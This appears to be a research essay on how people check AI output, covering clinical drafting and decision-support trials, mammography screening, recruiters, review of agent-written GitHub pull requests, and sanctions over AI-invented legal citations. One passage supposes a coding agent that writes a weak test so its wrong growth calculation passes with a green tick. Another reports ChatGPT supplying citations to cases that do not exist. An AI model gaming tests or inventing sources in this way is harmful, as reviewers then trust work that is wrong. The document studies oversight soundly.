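Three of the draft's four authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI. In their public summary, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues stress AI's enormous promise and present the main challenge as fitting it into workflows, which is work BCG can sell. This doesn't make the experiment wrong. Its lead author, Emma Wiles, is at Boston University, and the draft reports the null results for the full sample. But the public accounts make the findings sound stronger than the draft does. Rogelberg, for example,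 writes that the AI-employee group worried more about AI taking their jobs, whereas the draft reports no significant effect of the label on job insecurity.

### Telling people that they are responsible

A personnel-selection experiment that Kupfer and colleagues published in 2023 suggests that it may not do much for a manager to remind the researcher that the decision is hers, without using interviews, records or payoffs. People chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Beforehand, some read about their responsibility for the decision, some read that the system could make errors, and others received only general information.

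People who read about system errors checked the AI's recommendations more intensively, but people who read about their responsibility did not. Those who checked more intensively also tended to make better choices of applicant, although this is only a correlation.

The warning about errors gave people something to look for, as the lesson on automation errors did for Skitka's two-person crews. Just reminding people that they are responsible gives them nothing to look for. It also demands much less of them than the strict instructions in Le and Kunz's experiments did, because nobody asks them for an explanation afterwards.

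Accountability can also fail because of the person questioning the checker. Douer and Meyer, who study how people work with automation, measure a user's responsibility by how much she contributes to the outcome beyond what the automated system already determines. A researcher who accepts every figure in an AI tool's draft contributes nothing by this measure, even if she initials every page, because anyone who has seen the draft can predict all her decisions.

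In one of their experiments, people worked in pairs, with one making decisions using an automated aid while the other watched. The observers took too little account of what the aid could do and credited the users with more responsibility than their measured contribution warranted. Similarly, a manager who sees that someone approved a finished report may overlook how little that person could have added in one afternoon with a tool that is usually right.

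If the report turns out to be wrong, the researcher may take the blame for an error she had little chance of catching, a pattern the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. Fear of blame could also make her check defensively, by querying sound figures or sending everything to the engineer. The manager can avoid some of this by finding out, before asking the researcher to account for a missed error, whether she had the source, the time and the authority to stop the report.

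## Trials with working professionals: who drafts, who checks, who settles disagreements

Most of the laboratory experiments used students. Researchers have also studied doctors, nurses, radiologists and recruiters, who have training and a reputation to lose. In some of these studies, the AI writes first and a professional checks. In others, the professional works first and the AI checks, or the AI determines how many professionals look at a case.

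### The AI drafts and a doctor checks

Many hospital systems let patients write to their doctor through an online portal, and some use a language model to draft the replies. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation of this work that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

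Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. These ranges presumably run across the four drafts. If so, seven to nine doctors sent each draft unchanged, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. So a manager can't assume that an edited draft has been checked.

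Three-quarters of the doctors thought the drafts were safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental effort. More than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, which is probably a higher rate than in a tool that a hospital would keep. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so doctors may miss more in practice, but they may also notice more when they know the patient. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the simulation doesn't show whether their replies were worse than what they would have written without them.

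In real clinics, professionals discard most AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system for ten months and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI tool also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave people more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analyzed 146,000 portal conversations and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. Discarding four in five drafts offers some protection against errors, but only if the bad drafts are among those discarded.

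Checking a machine's draft can also work well. According to the review *For the record*, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make no sense in their sentence, so they may be easier to spot than omissions or a fluent mistake about a drug.

### A clinician decides and the AI checks

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. The clinical officer takes the history, makes the diagnosis and prescribes. Whenever she finishes an important field in the electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sends her notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. She can ignore a yellow signal. A red one opens a window that she must acknowledge, but she can still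 keep her decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

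Penda had to redesign the tool before clinicians paid much attention to it. The first version gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. Penda then made the checks automatic. If the tool waited until the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore ran the check as soon as the clinician left a field and cut the average wait to under three seconds. It also relaxed the threshold for red alerts, because the early ones required fuller histories than its clinicians could realistically take.

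Clinicians barely responded to the alerts in the first month. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved started at 35% to 40%, both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those whose alerts the software recorded without displaying. Penda then appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other group.

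The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% in the main period. Coaching and individual feedback may explain much of the increase, but Penda also made the software faster during the first month, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that began with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%. They may have become better clinicians, or learned what to write in the notes to keep the signal green. The raters saw only the notes, which were longer in the group with the tool, so better record-keeping could explain part of the apparent improvement in care. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group,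 a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A later randomised trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had supported the tool's development with computing credits and advice, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm.

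Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool, but the range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. A tool that prevents about one treatment error in eight would probably reduce failures by less than half, especially since many patients recover despite an error.

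Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so Penda may have benefited less from the same software than it did during the coaching campaign.

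Some alerts matter. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent one child home on any other day, but AI Consult prompted her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

The tool can compare a diagnosis with the notes and with treatment guidelines, but it can't examine the child. If the clinical officer doesn't record that the child is breathing fast, the model can't take that into account. Penda's arrangement therefore works best for errors in reasoning from the recorded facts, and less well when those facts are missing or wrong.

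### The AI decides how many radiologists look

Standard breast screening in Sweden uses *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms. The MASAI trial tested a non-generative AI system that gives each examination a risk score and marks suspicious areas on the images. According to Lund University, a second radiologist reads only the examinations that the system scores as higher risk.

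When two readers disagree about whether to call a woman back for further tests, screening programmes commonly use *arbitration*, in which a third radiologist decides, or a consensus meeting, where radiologists discuss the images together. Like the earlier "any two of three" committee, arbitration needs the third person only when the first two disagree. This uses little expert time, but it can't recover a cancer that both readers overlooked, because nobody refers the case to the third radiologist. With only one reader, no disagreement can arise, so the AI's score becomes the main way of choosing cases for another opinion.

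Earlier analyses of the trial found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If every examination would otherwise have had two readings, a 44% reduction leaves an average of 1.12 per examination, so about one woman in eight had a second reader.

Sending most cases to a single reader could have caused screening to miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore measured *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with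 AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading.

ecancer reports the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. But the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The extra detections don't seem to have come from calling back more healthy women. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

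Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 73.8% with standard double reading. This and the interval-cancer rate imply that double reading found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. A 29% increase would bring the AI group to about 6.4 per 1,000 and its sensitivity to about 80%. So the AI arrangement found roughly 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may still save lives, though some might never have caused symptoms.

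MASAI is the best-measured escalation arrangement available, because the researchers followed the women whom screening had cleared. To copy it, a consultancy would need a score that predicts which drafts contain errors, and would have to recheck some low-scoring drafts to see what the single reader had missed. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right cases for two readers, because the AI also showed radiologists where to look.

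### Two nurses and one medicine

Hospitals often require two nurses to confirm the patient, drug and dose before giving a high-risk medicine. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that this double checking leads to fewer errors than single checking, as *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports. Most of the studies that compared the two either didn't define an independent check or didn't measure whether nurses carried one out. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* makes a stronger claim, citing the review as showing that double checking, as nurses practise it, is not effective.

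*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse removed 29% of the errors that the first one left, or one error for about every 1,160 medicines. That is far less than the 80% that an independent colleague removed in the earlier calculation.

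This may be partly because staff often don't do the second check as the hospital intended. In the simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items on a double-check list. They checked the dosage most often, but only 48% did so. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists obstacles including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. That belief is understandable when about 997 medicines in 1,000 are correct.

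### Better advice and less effort

The medical studies differ in too many ways to show how much an AI's accuracy affects the effort of the person checking it. Dell'Acqua kept the roles the same and varied only the AI's accuracy. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's mathematics score.

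Recruiters either worked without AI or received recommendations from a non-generative AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Those with AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters learned whether each of their first 12 decisions was correct but got no feedback on the other 32, which Dell'Acqua used for the main results. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

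All three AI systems improved recruiters' decisions on average. But recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application and followed the AI less often than those with the 85% system. They also scored higher on a measure that combined the correctness of a decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, though their lead was less certain on a simple count of correct decisions. This is good evidence that better AI can reduce effort, but weaker evidence that it leads to more wrong decisions.

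In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI made better decisions than those with no AI. A passage from Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, overstates the harm by reporting that their decisions were worse.

Most of the 75% system's advantage came from more experienced recruiters. They were more willing to disagree with it and more likely to be right when they did. When the AI was always right, that willingness lowered their accuracy, because every disagreement was a mistake. Making the AI worse is therefore a crude remedy that helps only if the person can correct its errors. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives or a more engaging task might also keep people attentive.

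### Does it matter who goes first?

The table shows how much each check achieved in the studies that allow an estimate.

| Work | Who works first | Who checks | How common errors were | Errors removed by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | AI | Doctor | 22% of drafts | 25–35% |
| Dictated medical notes | Speech recognition | People | 63.6% of notes | 88% |
| Treatment decisions at Penda | Clinical officer | AI | 57% of visits | 13% |
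| Giving medicines | Nurse | Second nurse | 0.3% of medicines | 29% |

(Several figures are calculations from the published results. The last row starts from the errors that remain after one nurse's check.)

The order of roles alone can't explain these differences. The machine works first in both of the top two rows, yet human checkers removed nearly nine-tenths of the errors in one and about a third in the other. Penda's arrangement comes last in the table, even though its AI gave mostly sound advice, because that advice could remove an error only if clinicians acted on it.

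Whether the AI drafts or checks affects what happens when a check fails. A doctor who misses a false statement in an AI draft may expose the patient to an error that the doctor would never have made, whereas a patient is usually no worse off than without the tool if AI Consult misses a clinician's wrong prescription. This advantage would shrink if clinicians became careless because they expected the AI to catch their mistakes, but the falling number of initial red alerts suggests that this didn't happen during Penda's ten-week study. The drawback is that the clinician still does all the original work. In that study, the median visit lasted 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without, though the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

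Feedback and the AI's error rate can change the results even when whether the person or the AI goes first stays the same. Penda's clinicians always went first, but they left fewer alerts unresolved once they received coaching and saw figures on their own performance. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study always received the AI's advice before deciding, and those with the less accurate AI put in more effort.

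None of these studies took one kind of work and randomly assigned whether the AI drafted and a person checked, or the reverse. The consultancy could try this by randomly picking half of its reports for the AI to draft and the researcher to check, while she drafts the other half for the AI to check. She should spend the same number of hours on each half. Otherwise, the reports she drafts might be better only because she spent longer with the sources.

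## Software teams: who reviews code written by AI agents

Unlike the consultancy, most software teams store their code on a platform such as GitHub, which logs who proposed each change, who commented on it and who accepted it. Researchers can therefore study thousands of real reviews of AI-written code without running an experiment. The logs show fairly reliably who took part in a review, but they are poor evidence of how many errors it caught.

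### From request to merge

Suppose the consultancy uses a small program to read the ministry's table and calculate how fast installations are growing. The ministry changes the layout of its spreadsheet, and the analyst asks a *coding agent*, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, to update the program. The agent changes a copy of the code and opens a *pull request*, a proposed change submitted for review. The request shows the old and new lines side by side, a description of the change and the results of automatic tests. A colleague reads it and comments, asks for changes or approves. Someone with permission then *merges* the request, adding the change to the program the whole firm uses. If the change causes trouble later, the firm can *revert*, or undo, it.

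The agent is the drafter, and the person who merges the code is the decision-maker. GitHub calls a colleague who looks at the code a "reviewer", regardless of what they looked at. That colleague is a verifier only if they check the code against something else, for example by calculating one growth rate by hand. The escalation point is usually whoever knows that part of the program best. The accountable person is harder to identify, because people can normally explain and fix code they wrote themselves, but an analyst who used an agent may never have read its code.

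Automated tests help only if they check the right thing. Suppose installations rose from 100,000 to 114,000, and the agent's code divides the increase by the new figure instead of the old one. The program then reports growth of 12.3% instead of 14%. If the agent also wrote the test, and the test checks only that the answer is a percentage between 0 and 100, the wrong calculation passes and the colleague reviewing the code sees a green tick.

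Agents now write a lot of code. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This percentage is self-reported and doesn't show who reviewed the code. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex created over 400,000 pull requests in public projects within two months of its release.

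### Who leaves a trace

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed another 23%, so 84% had no recorded review by a person. Of the 12,975 requests with a review, agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and agents and people together 31%. (The paper's text gives 40% for the last group, but its table has 31%, and only that figure makes the shares add up to 100%.)

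Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written requests in the same projects, and people took part in about 30% of each. This comparison doesn't suggest that people check code less when an agent wrote it.

| In projects with both kinds of request | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
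| Only people took part (share of reviewed requests) | 8% | 25% |
| Only agents took part (share of reviewed requests) | 58% | 53% |
| Orders to an AI agent (share of people's comments) | 26% | 2% |

Whether people review a pull request seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote it. In the popular projects outside this comparison, people left a trace on only about 10% of agent-written pull requests. The comparison within projects is rough because Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

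People can also take part in a review without examining the code closely. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written pull requests told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failing test. The person may have studied the code before giving that instruction, or may only have noticed that the test failed. Duma and colleagues put nearly all the other comments into one category, which includes detailed criticism of the code as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

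Duma and colleagues point out that people may inspect code without leaving a comment. In their figures, a silent approval counts as no review. The developer who asked for the change may also have read it before the pull request was opened. The share of pull requests that nobody checked could therefore be well below 84%. It could also be higher if many of the people who took part only gave instructions.

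*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of the same 33,596 requests into their software. Only 16% of the requests had any recorded human review, so more than half of the total were merged without one. Projects merged 83% of the requests that Codex wrote, and the median time to a decision on those was under an hour. Many of the developers who merged them may have assigned the work to the agent themselves, in which case one person was responsible for verifying the code, deciding whether to merge it and answering for the result.

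### When another agent reviews the code

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In the popular projects that Duma and colleagues studied, an AI system reviewed about 35% of agent-written requests. The share may be higher there because popular projects install more review tools, and because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted only reviews that carried a recognisable mark of a known product. Their count of requests with such a review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

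In 84% of the cases they found, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. Whether that counts as verification depends on what the reviewing agent does. If it runs the consultancy's program on last year's table and compares the answer with the published figure, it is using evidence outside the draft. If it only rereads the code, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Having a different product review the code may help less than a manager expects, because two products can run on the same model.

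AI reviews usually arrive within minutes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found a median wait of 1.2 minutes when one product reviewed another's code and 4.7 minutes when a product reviewed its own. They also counted the comments and sorted those from one review tool by type. None of these measures would show whether a review missed a defect. A reviewing agent could suggest tidier variable names, overlook the wrong divisor in the growth calculation, and still look quick and productive.

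Chowdhury and colleagues found that projects merged 45% of the 281 pull requests on which only review agents had commented, and 68% of the 1,176 on which only people had. They conclude that review agents should support human reviewers instead of replacing them. That may be good advice, but the merge rate is weak evidence for it, because a review agent that found serious faults would lower the rate. People also choose which requests to review, so agents may have been left with the ones nobody wanted. Consistent with this, 20% of the requests with only agents' comments were still open, compared with 10% of those with only people's comments.

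Chowdhury and colleagues also measured what share of the agents' comments concerned important problems, such as crashes, security holes and poor performance. They searched for keywords and checked the matches by hand. In 60% of the 98 abandoned requests that only agents had reviewed, less than about a third of the comments concerned such problems. They blame the unimportant comments for many of the abandonments, but they didn't measure the share of such comments in merged requests, where it may have been just as high. The measure also doesn't account for faults that the agents didn't mention.

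In an earlier analysis they cite, developers acted on 60% of people's comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent. This suggests a more practical problem, which Penda also had with its early alerts.

### Counting rounds, merges and reverts

Other researchers have looked for signs of quality in what happens to a request after it opens. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. More rounds could mean that people were more careful, that the code was worse to begin with, or that the agent broke something while fixing something else. The number of rounds also doesn't show whether reviewers missed defects, because missing a defect adds no rounds and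 may reduce the number needed.

Nachuma and Zibran studied which requests projects merged. Having at least one review was the strongest predictor of a merge, while large changes were less likely to be merged. The researchers warn that these are only associations. Reviewers may pick requests that already look promising, so a merge after a review doesn't prove that the review improved the code. Nachuma and Zibran also examined 60 requests more closely. All 30 merged ones had gone through useful exchanges in which a reviewer asked for something specific and the agent supplied it. Those exchanges probably improved some of the code, but both analyses count a merged request as a success even if it contains a hidden fault.

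He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers whose output doubled while their merge and revert rates stayed flat. The revert rate is more useful to a manager than the merge rate, because teams sometimes undo a change after finding a fault in it. The flat revert rate is some evidence that the average change didn't get much worse. However, if a team merges twice as many changes and reverts the same share, it has twice as many reverts to handle.

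A count of reverts also misses many defects and includes some changes that had none. Teams may revert sound code because they have redesigned something, which is one reason Nachuma and Zibran did not use reverts as a main measure. Teams can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. And they won't revert a fault that nobody has noticed, such as the growth calculation that gives 12.3% instead of 14%.

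### What developers do with their own agents' code

The developer who requested an agent's work is usually the first person to see it. Logs don't record what people were thinking when they checked the code, so some researchers have asked them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company.

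One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would later rely on that developer's understanding of the code when making decisions. This is process accountability in Lerner and Tetlock's sense.

Others took shortcuts. Some checked the plan the agent wrote beforehand and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and many skimmed the code or the agent's summary. One gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed, much as the quiz teams did when two AI systems gave the same answer.

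Another developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and told the researchers, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." A manager who asked whether someone had read all the code would get a truthful yes, even though the reviewer didn't feel qualified to judge it.

An agent asked to correct a mistake may also alter other parts of the code, so a careful developer has to review the whole change again. Several of the developers interviewed tried to reduce this work by agreeing on a plan in advance and giving the agent small tasks that they could test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the small tasks made watching unnecessary, so these developers may need to supervise more closely when they hand over longer tasks.

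### How reviewers treat other people's requests

The next person to check the code is often someone who didn't ask for it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) evidently reports on the same survey, in which respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

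| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Rewrite part of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Approve with a note if something remains uncertain | 19.8% | 5.5% |
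| Block approval if something remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop if it is unclear who owns the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Many reviewers screen requests to merge AI-written code before they read the code itself. Two-thirds wait until the automatic tests pass, 57% want a clear description, and 42% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a request, which 65% give, is a vague description that seems AI-generated. About half put off very large requests that nobody has split up, and about half put off requests that change the program's behavior without adding tests.

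Outright refusal is less common. When the survey asked about newcomers who seem to have submitted an agent's work and may never return, only 13% of reviewers said they would close a request because it looked like unedited AI output. More than half said they would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change. This check is like the manager asking the researcher how she knows that the figure is 14%, and it is harder to pass with a polished paragraph.

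Several reviewers wanted evidence that matched the risk, such as a trial run and a plan for undoing a database change, or screenshots of a change to what users see. Reviewers were particularly suspicious of requests to tidy code without altering its behaviour. If the tests passed, 52% would probably accept such a change without further explanation from a person, but only 20% would do so if AI had written it. Rahman and colleagues consider this gap an upper estimate of the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI-written code always came second and had slightly different wording.

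People may also be less strict in practice than they say. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. Whether the label named a person or an AI system as the author had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. Unlike a merge rate, the number of incorrect revisions accepted measures missed errors.

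The experiment and the survey could both be right, because labelling a short piece of code doesn't reproduce much of what reviewers complain about, such as sprawling changes and submitters who can't answer questions. But if people miss errors because the code is complex, limiting the size and complexity of each request would probably help more than requiring agents to identify themselves. The limit should apply to human-written requests as well.

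### Who bears the cost

In the survey, 78% of reviewers said they had more requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Several resented doing work that the submitter had skipped. One complained of a request that saved its author ten minutes but took an hour to review.

Rahman and colleagues call this transferred work *reviewability debt*. It arises when a request looks finished but the reviewer still has to find out what it is for, whether the tests cover the right cases or who will maintain it. At the consultancy, the analyst could spare his colleague most of this work by taking a few minutes to calculate one growth rate by hand from the ministry's table and attach it. Otherwise, his colleague would have to find the table and do the same calculation without knowing which case had worried the analyst.

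Reviewers reported giving higher priority to running AI-written code and checking its tests, and lower priority to writing feedback. Some no longer wrote long explanations for people who seemed to be passing on an agent's output. Programmers learn a project partly through feedback, so less of it could leave the project with fewer capable reviewers later.

Newcomers may find it harder to get their contributions accepted. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. The projects may have protected their reviewers by turning away people who would have become useful members.

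Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person's involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose that they had used AI. Reviewers in the survey also suggested limiting how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open, and sending changes that affect passwords or permissions to a specialist. Both rules limit the demands on people whose time is scarce, as the consultancy does when it sends the engineer only the riskiest drafts. They don't by themselves keep anyone attentive, which gets harder as errors become rarer.

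### Linking a review to later defects

Before coding agents were common, McIntosh and colleagues found that software components with little review had more defects after release. This is a reason to worry about the requests with no recorded review. But the study found an association in code written by people who usually understood it, and it doesn't show how many defects an extra review of an agent's work would prevent.

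Researchers have to clean the records even to find out who reviewed the code. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests that the dataset had labelled as human-written but that came from automated accounts or AI agents. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb set aside 38% of the requests they had first suspected of being agent-written, mostly because the only clue was the name of a branch (a working copy of the code), and any user can choose that name. The cleaned logs can show which people and agents commented, in what order and how quickly, and whether the project merged the code. An approval shows that someone accepted the change, but not whether they ran it.

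Teams don't choose at random which changes to review, so a researcher measuring whether review reduces errors also has to account for how they choose. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 changes in a year. Of these, 100 affect payments, and 20 of those contain a fault. The other 900 are routine, and 18 of them contain a fault. A person reviews only the payment changes and catches half of their faults. In the firm's records, 10% of the reviewed changes still contain a fault, compared with 2% of the unreviewed ones. Comparing these rates makes review look harmful, even though it removed 10 faults.

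The bias can also make review look more effective than it is. A careful team may review every change, but also write better tests and give its agents clearer instructions. Its software will have fewer defects, and the reviewers may get credit for what the tests and instructions achieved. Adjusting for the size of the changes and the team's experience would help, but the logs don't record how carefully the analyst read the code before he opened the request.

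A firm that merges many routine changes could choose at random which ones a person must review. It would then have to trace each later fault to the change that introduced it, including faults the team fixed without reverting the change.

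## Published failures and the chain of people behind them

Software logs can show that nobody reviewed a change, but not why. Court records sometimes show why a check was missed, because a judge can order everyone involved to explain what they did and what they thought their colleagues were doing. In four of the five cases below, documents with invented references or books passed through several people before an outsider noticed the errors. In the fifth, news of a security incident took three months to reach senior officials.

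### An outline that nobody checked

The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates jointly represented the policyholder in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, asked for a brief on which documents the insurer could withhold. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his sanctions order along with the lawyers' sworn statements.

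Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, used AI tools to research an outline while he was busy preparing for another trial. He emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and nobody asked whether he had used it. An associate there turned the outline into a brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

| Lawyer | What he did | What he assumed |
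|---|---|---|
| Partner, Ellis George | Wrote the outline and approved the final text | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Drafted the brief and checked the cases he had found himself | Ellis George had already checked the outline |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Commented on the argument | Ellis George would check the citations before filing |

The associate clearly knew how to verify a citation. But he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards, so he did not check the citations he had inherited, even though they were the ones whose origins he knew least about.

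A small check would probably have exposed the problem. If someone had picked three of the 27 citations at random and looked them up, the chance of hitting at least one of the nine faulty ones would have been about 72%. With five citations it would have been 89%. (Some of the errors were minor, such as a wrong page number, and a hurried checker might have corrected one and moved on.)

Wilner looked up some of the cases because the brief had nearly persuaded him. He told the lawyers that he couldn't confirm two of them. Later that day they sent a revised brief that fixed those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The K&L Gates partner had assumed that only those two were affected, probably by problems with uploading the file. The lawyers checked every citation only after Wilner threatened sanctions, which took them three days.

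Wilner considered the second filing perhaps the worst part of the episode. He threw out the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He penalised no individual lawyer, calling the affair "a collective debacle". The firms' client, the policyholder, paid none of the money, but Wilner refused her requests about the documents.

### Two motions with four names on each

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the law firm Butler Snow defended the former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 the firm filed two motions containing five false citations. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama gives each lawyer's account of how the citations got into the motions.

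William Cranford wrote the first drafts. Matthew Reeves, a partner who supervised him, added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court that he didn't normally check citations added by his supervisors. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, didn't read the first motion. He approved the second within about fifteen minutes of receiving it. Lunsford explained that Reeves had already reviewed it, and said he would have read it more carefully "if I was the sole reviewing attorney". That sounds like social loafing, although he was explaining himself to the judge who would decide his punishment.

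According to Lunsford, the group expected whoever added a citation to make sure it was right. This made the responsibility clear and avoided checking everything twice, but nobody else could tell whether Reeves had checked the citations he added. In the second motion, his additions weren't even marked as changes.

Each motion listed four lawyers at the end. One lawyer on the first motion had only received copies of the drafts. One on the second had never seen it, and Cranford had listed her by mistake. None of the four on either motion had looked up the citations, though a judge might reasonably have expected that at least one of them had.

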